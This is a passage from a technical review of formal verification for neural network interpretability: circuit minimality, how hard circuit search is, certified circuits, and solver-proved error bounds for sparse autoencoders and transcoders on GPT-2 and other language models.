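Hadad and colleagues define four levels of minimality, which they illustrate with the XOR network described earlier. Its six parts are x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2 and 0, and its output always equals x2.

| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | The first five parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | x2 and both copies of x1 |
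| Subset-minimal | Removing any combination of parts breaks it | One x1 and one x1 XOR x2 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | x2 |

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that a circuit can meet an influential earlier set of criteria, including minimality, even when a smaller circuit also meets them.

If adding parts can break a working circuit, a search that removes one part at a time can stop before it reaches a subset-minimal circuit, which is one that contains no smaller working circuit. In the XOR network, for example, x2 works alone, but x2 with one copy of x1 does not. If adding parts never breaks a working circuit, a single pass through the network is enough to find a subset-minimal one.

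Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when a circuit must satisfy both guarantees together and the replacement values come from a set of images at least as large as the input set. A part outside the circuit may take any permitted value. Adding it to the circuit fixes it at its true value, which is one of the permitted ones, so the addition can only rule out failures. The proof assumes that permitted values can be combined freely, for example by taking one neuron's value from one image and another neuron's value from a different image. This assumption can fail because real activations often depend on each other.

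The researchers look for the smallest circuit using blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal breaks the full network. Every working circuit must include at least one part from each blocking set. If the blocking sets are {A}, {B, C} and {C, D}, the smallest selection that includes a part from each is A and C, so no working circuit can have fewer than two parts. If the solver then proves that A and C together form a working circuit, it is a smallest one.

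On the digit network, this took thousands of solver checks per image, even though the researchers considered only blocking sets of up to three parts. Some circuits from the simpler search were as small as possible.

### How hard the search is

Finding small circuits is hard even when nobody has to prove that they work over a continuous set of inputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a fully connected network contains a circuit of a given size that reproduces its output on a single input. Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is thought to be harder, because checking even one proposed circuit means ruling out a counterexample among all possible inputs.

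The search remains hard even if the network is shallow or if a circuit only has to be close to the smallest. However, these are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far points against it.

Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find. For a single input, a binary search through an ordered list of parts can find a point where removing one more part changes the output. With 34 parts, this takes about five or six checks. Testing every part once takes 34 checks, and repeating this until no more parts can be removed may take several hundred. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular circuit-finding methods work because they are good at finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may include many unnecessary parts.

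Each of those checks is a hard problem for a solver. On CIFAR-10, Hadad and colleagues' search took an average of about 41 seconds per filter. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so checking each one once at that speed would take more than 17 days, and checks on a language model would be much slower.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee, which takes less computation. It guarantees that a circuit stays the same when someone adds, removes or replaces a few of the examples used to find it. The method repeats the search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps the parts that nearly always appear. For instance, if each example has a 90% chance of being left out of a subset and a part must appear in more than 95% of the searches, the decision to include that part withstands up to five changes.

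The method needs no solver, so it works on much larger models, including GPT-2 Small. Its circuits had up to 80% fewer parts than those from ordinary searches and often worked better on unusual images. But the guarantee is statistical. It also doesn't limit how far the circuit's output can differ from the model's, so a search could find the same unfaithful circuit every time.

### Bounding the error of a replacement network

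Ladner and Althoff first tested whether a replacement network's features stay the same when a sentence changes slightly but keeps its meaning. In all five model families they tried, including GPT-2, Gemma and Llama, small rewordings changed many of the 20 most active features.

The replacement networks could still be faithful, because the models themselves may process the reworded sentences differently. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bounded how far an autoencoder's output can be from the original activations, and how far a transcoder's output can be from the real layer's output.

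As in Hadad and colleagues' method, the solver treats the two computations as one network. The bound δ is the largest error in any single activation over a box of possible activations around each sentence. A search for bad cases gives a lower limit on the true worst error, and the solver gives an upper limit.

Solvers can handle replacement networks even though these networks are very wide. The GPT-2 autoencoder, for example, has 24,576 features for 768 activations. Because it has only one nonlinear layer and the input set is a box, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each feature's weighted sum. The solver can then combine the layers on either side of the nonlinear layer into a 768-by-768 matrix, so it never has to track a set in 24,576 dimensions. A typical check of one layer on one sentence took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

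The error was substantial in every layer of GPT-2 and grew towards the output. Loose bounds alone can't explain the growth, because the worst errors the researchers actually found also grew. Transcoders generally had larger errors than autoencoders, as expected, because they have to imitate a computation instead of copying their input.

### Retraining an autoencoder for verification

Certified training usually changes the model that people want to use, but Ladner and Althoff left GPT-2 unchanged and retrained only the autoencoder for its layer 6. They added a penalty on the size of the error set that the solver computes. The proved error bound fell by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell, from 74.4 to 13.9 (81%), although the training did not explicitly reward sparsity.

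This is one of the few cases in which someone trained a network for verification and then measured something that interpretability researchers care about. The result is encouraging because an explanation with 14 features is much shorter than one with 74. But fewer active features are not necessarily more meaningful, and Ladner and Althoff did not check whether the features' descriptions still fitted after retraining. They also retrained on only 600 sentences, so the autoencoder could have lost features that were rarely active in those sentences.

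The retrained autoencoder is also somewhat less accurate on the original sentences, which raises the error bound when the input set is very small. When activations could change by only 0.01, retraining nearly tripled the median bound, from 11 to 30. When they could change by up to 0.1, retraining reduced it from 320 to 95. Even after the 90% improvement in the main experiment, the median bound was still about 50, although the boxes typically allowed each activation to change by about 0.7. For a quarter of the sentences, the bound was above 870.

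The number of features active on the original sentence can also differ greatly from the number that could become active nearby. For the version in the last row of the table, the researchers restricted how the weights could change during retraining.

| Autoencoder | Active on the original sentence | Could be active somewhere in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4 | 8,433 |
| Retrained | 13.9 | 5,569 |
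| Retrained with restricted changes | 143.8 | 4,384 |

The third, restricted autoencoder has the most active features on the original sentence but the fewest that could be active elsewhere in the box. This leaves a solver with fewer features to consider, although a person reading only the original sentence would prefer the second autoencoder. The earlier problem with ReLU neurons was similar, because a neuron can be off for the original input and still be unstable.

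Ladner and Althoff also calculated how many of the 20 most active features must stay in the top 20 throughout the box. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value. Only two or three of the 20 met this condition, so someone who explained a sentence by its top 20 features could count on only those two or three to stay in the top 20 after a small change.

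The researchers attribute this mostly to GPT-2, whose next-token prediction changed 21% of the time even with the smallest rewordings. A faithful autoencoder should reflect such changes, so forcing its features to stay the same would make it worse. An autoencoder that always activated the same features would pass this test perfectly but reveal nothing. The calculation may also be too pessimistic, because it lets every rival feature reach its highest value at once, which may not be possible.

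These guarantees apply to one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box from activations they had recorded for reworded sentences, so the activations for another rewording could fall outside it. To cover the whole model, they would have to prove that every possible output of one block of layers lies inside the box for the next. The boxes are still too small for that. Even a faithful autoencoder may have too few features to represent something that matters for safety.

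### Would verification-friendly models make these checks cheaper?

Neither group tested this directly. Hadad and colleagues did not compare networks trained in different ways, and Ladner and Althoff did not retrain the language model. A direct test would be to train the same classifier with and without a stability penalty, run the circuit search on both, and compare the solver times and the circuits.

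Training neurons to be stable should help somewhat, because the joined network contains the full network and the solver doesn't have to branch on stable neurons. But ablation can make a stable neuron unstable in the circuit. Suppose a neuron computes a + b − 0.5, where a runs from 0 to 1 and b always equals 1 − a. The result is always 0.5, so the neuron is stable. If the researcher sets b to zero, the result becomes a − 0.5, which can have either sign, so the neuron is unstable. Training would therefore have to keep neurons stable in the circuits as well as in the full network, and nobody knows in advance which circuits the search will consider.

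A more stable language model could also make replacement networks easier to verify. If its activations changed less when someone reworded a sentence, the boxes could be smaller, the error bounds would probably be tighter, and more of the top features might provably stay the same. Ladner and Althoff suggest that developers could retrain parts of a model for this purpose. Retraining could make the model much less capable, given how much certified training reduces the accuracy of image classifiers.

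The replacement network's design also matters. GPT-2's autoencoders use ReLU, Llama's use TopK, and Gemma's use an activation function that jumps from zero to a positive value. The gap between the largest error found and the upper limit the solver proved was wider for Llama and Gemma than for GPT-2. Llama's autoencoder keeps 32 of its 131,072 features active. In the first layer, even the smallest rewordings left more than 5,000 features that the solver could neither rule in nor rule out, and the largest left nearly all features undecided. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the jumps and TopK's selection step, although the models also differ in other ways.

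Some architectures make a related check easy. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines which inputs one can remove without changing a system's decisions. In general, proving that a single input is unnecessary is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution. But Simas also studied a decision tree that classifies digits, reading each image as 16 blocks with four possible values each. Every leaf of the tree covers a simple box of inputs and gives one prediction, so comparing the boxes shows which blocks are needed across all 4^16 possible images. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 test images, but preserving the predictions on all possible images required 15.
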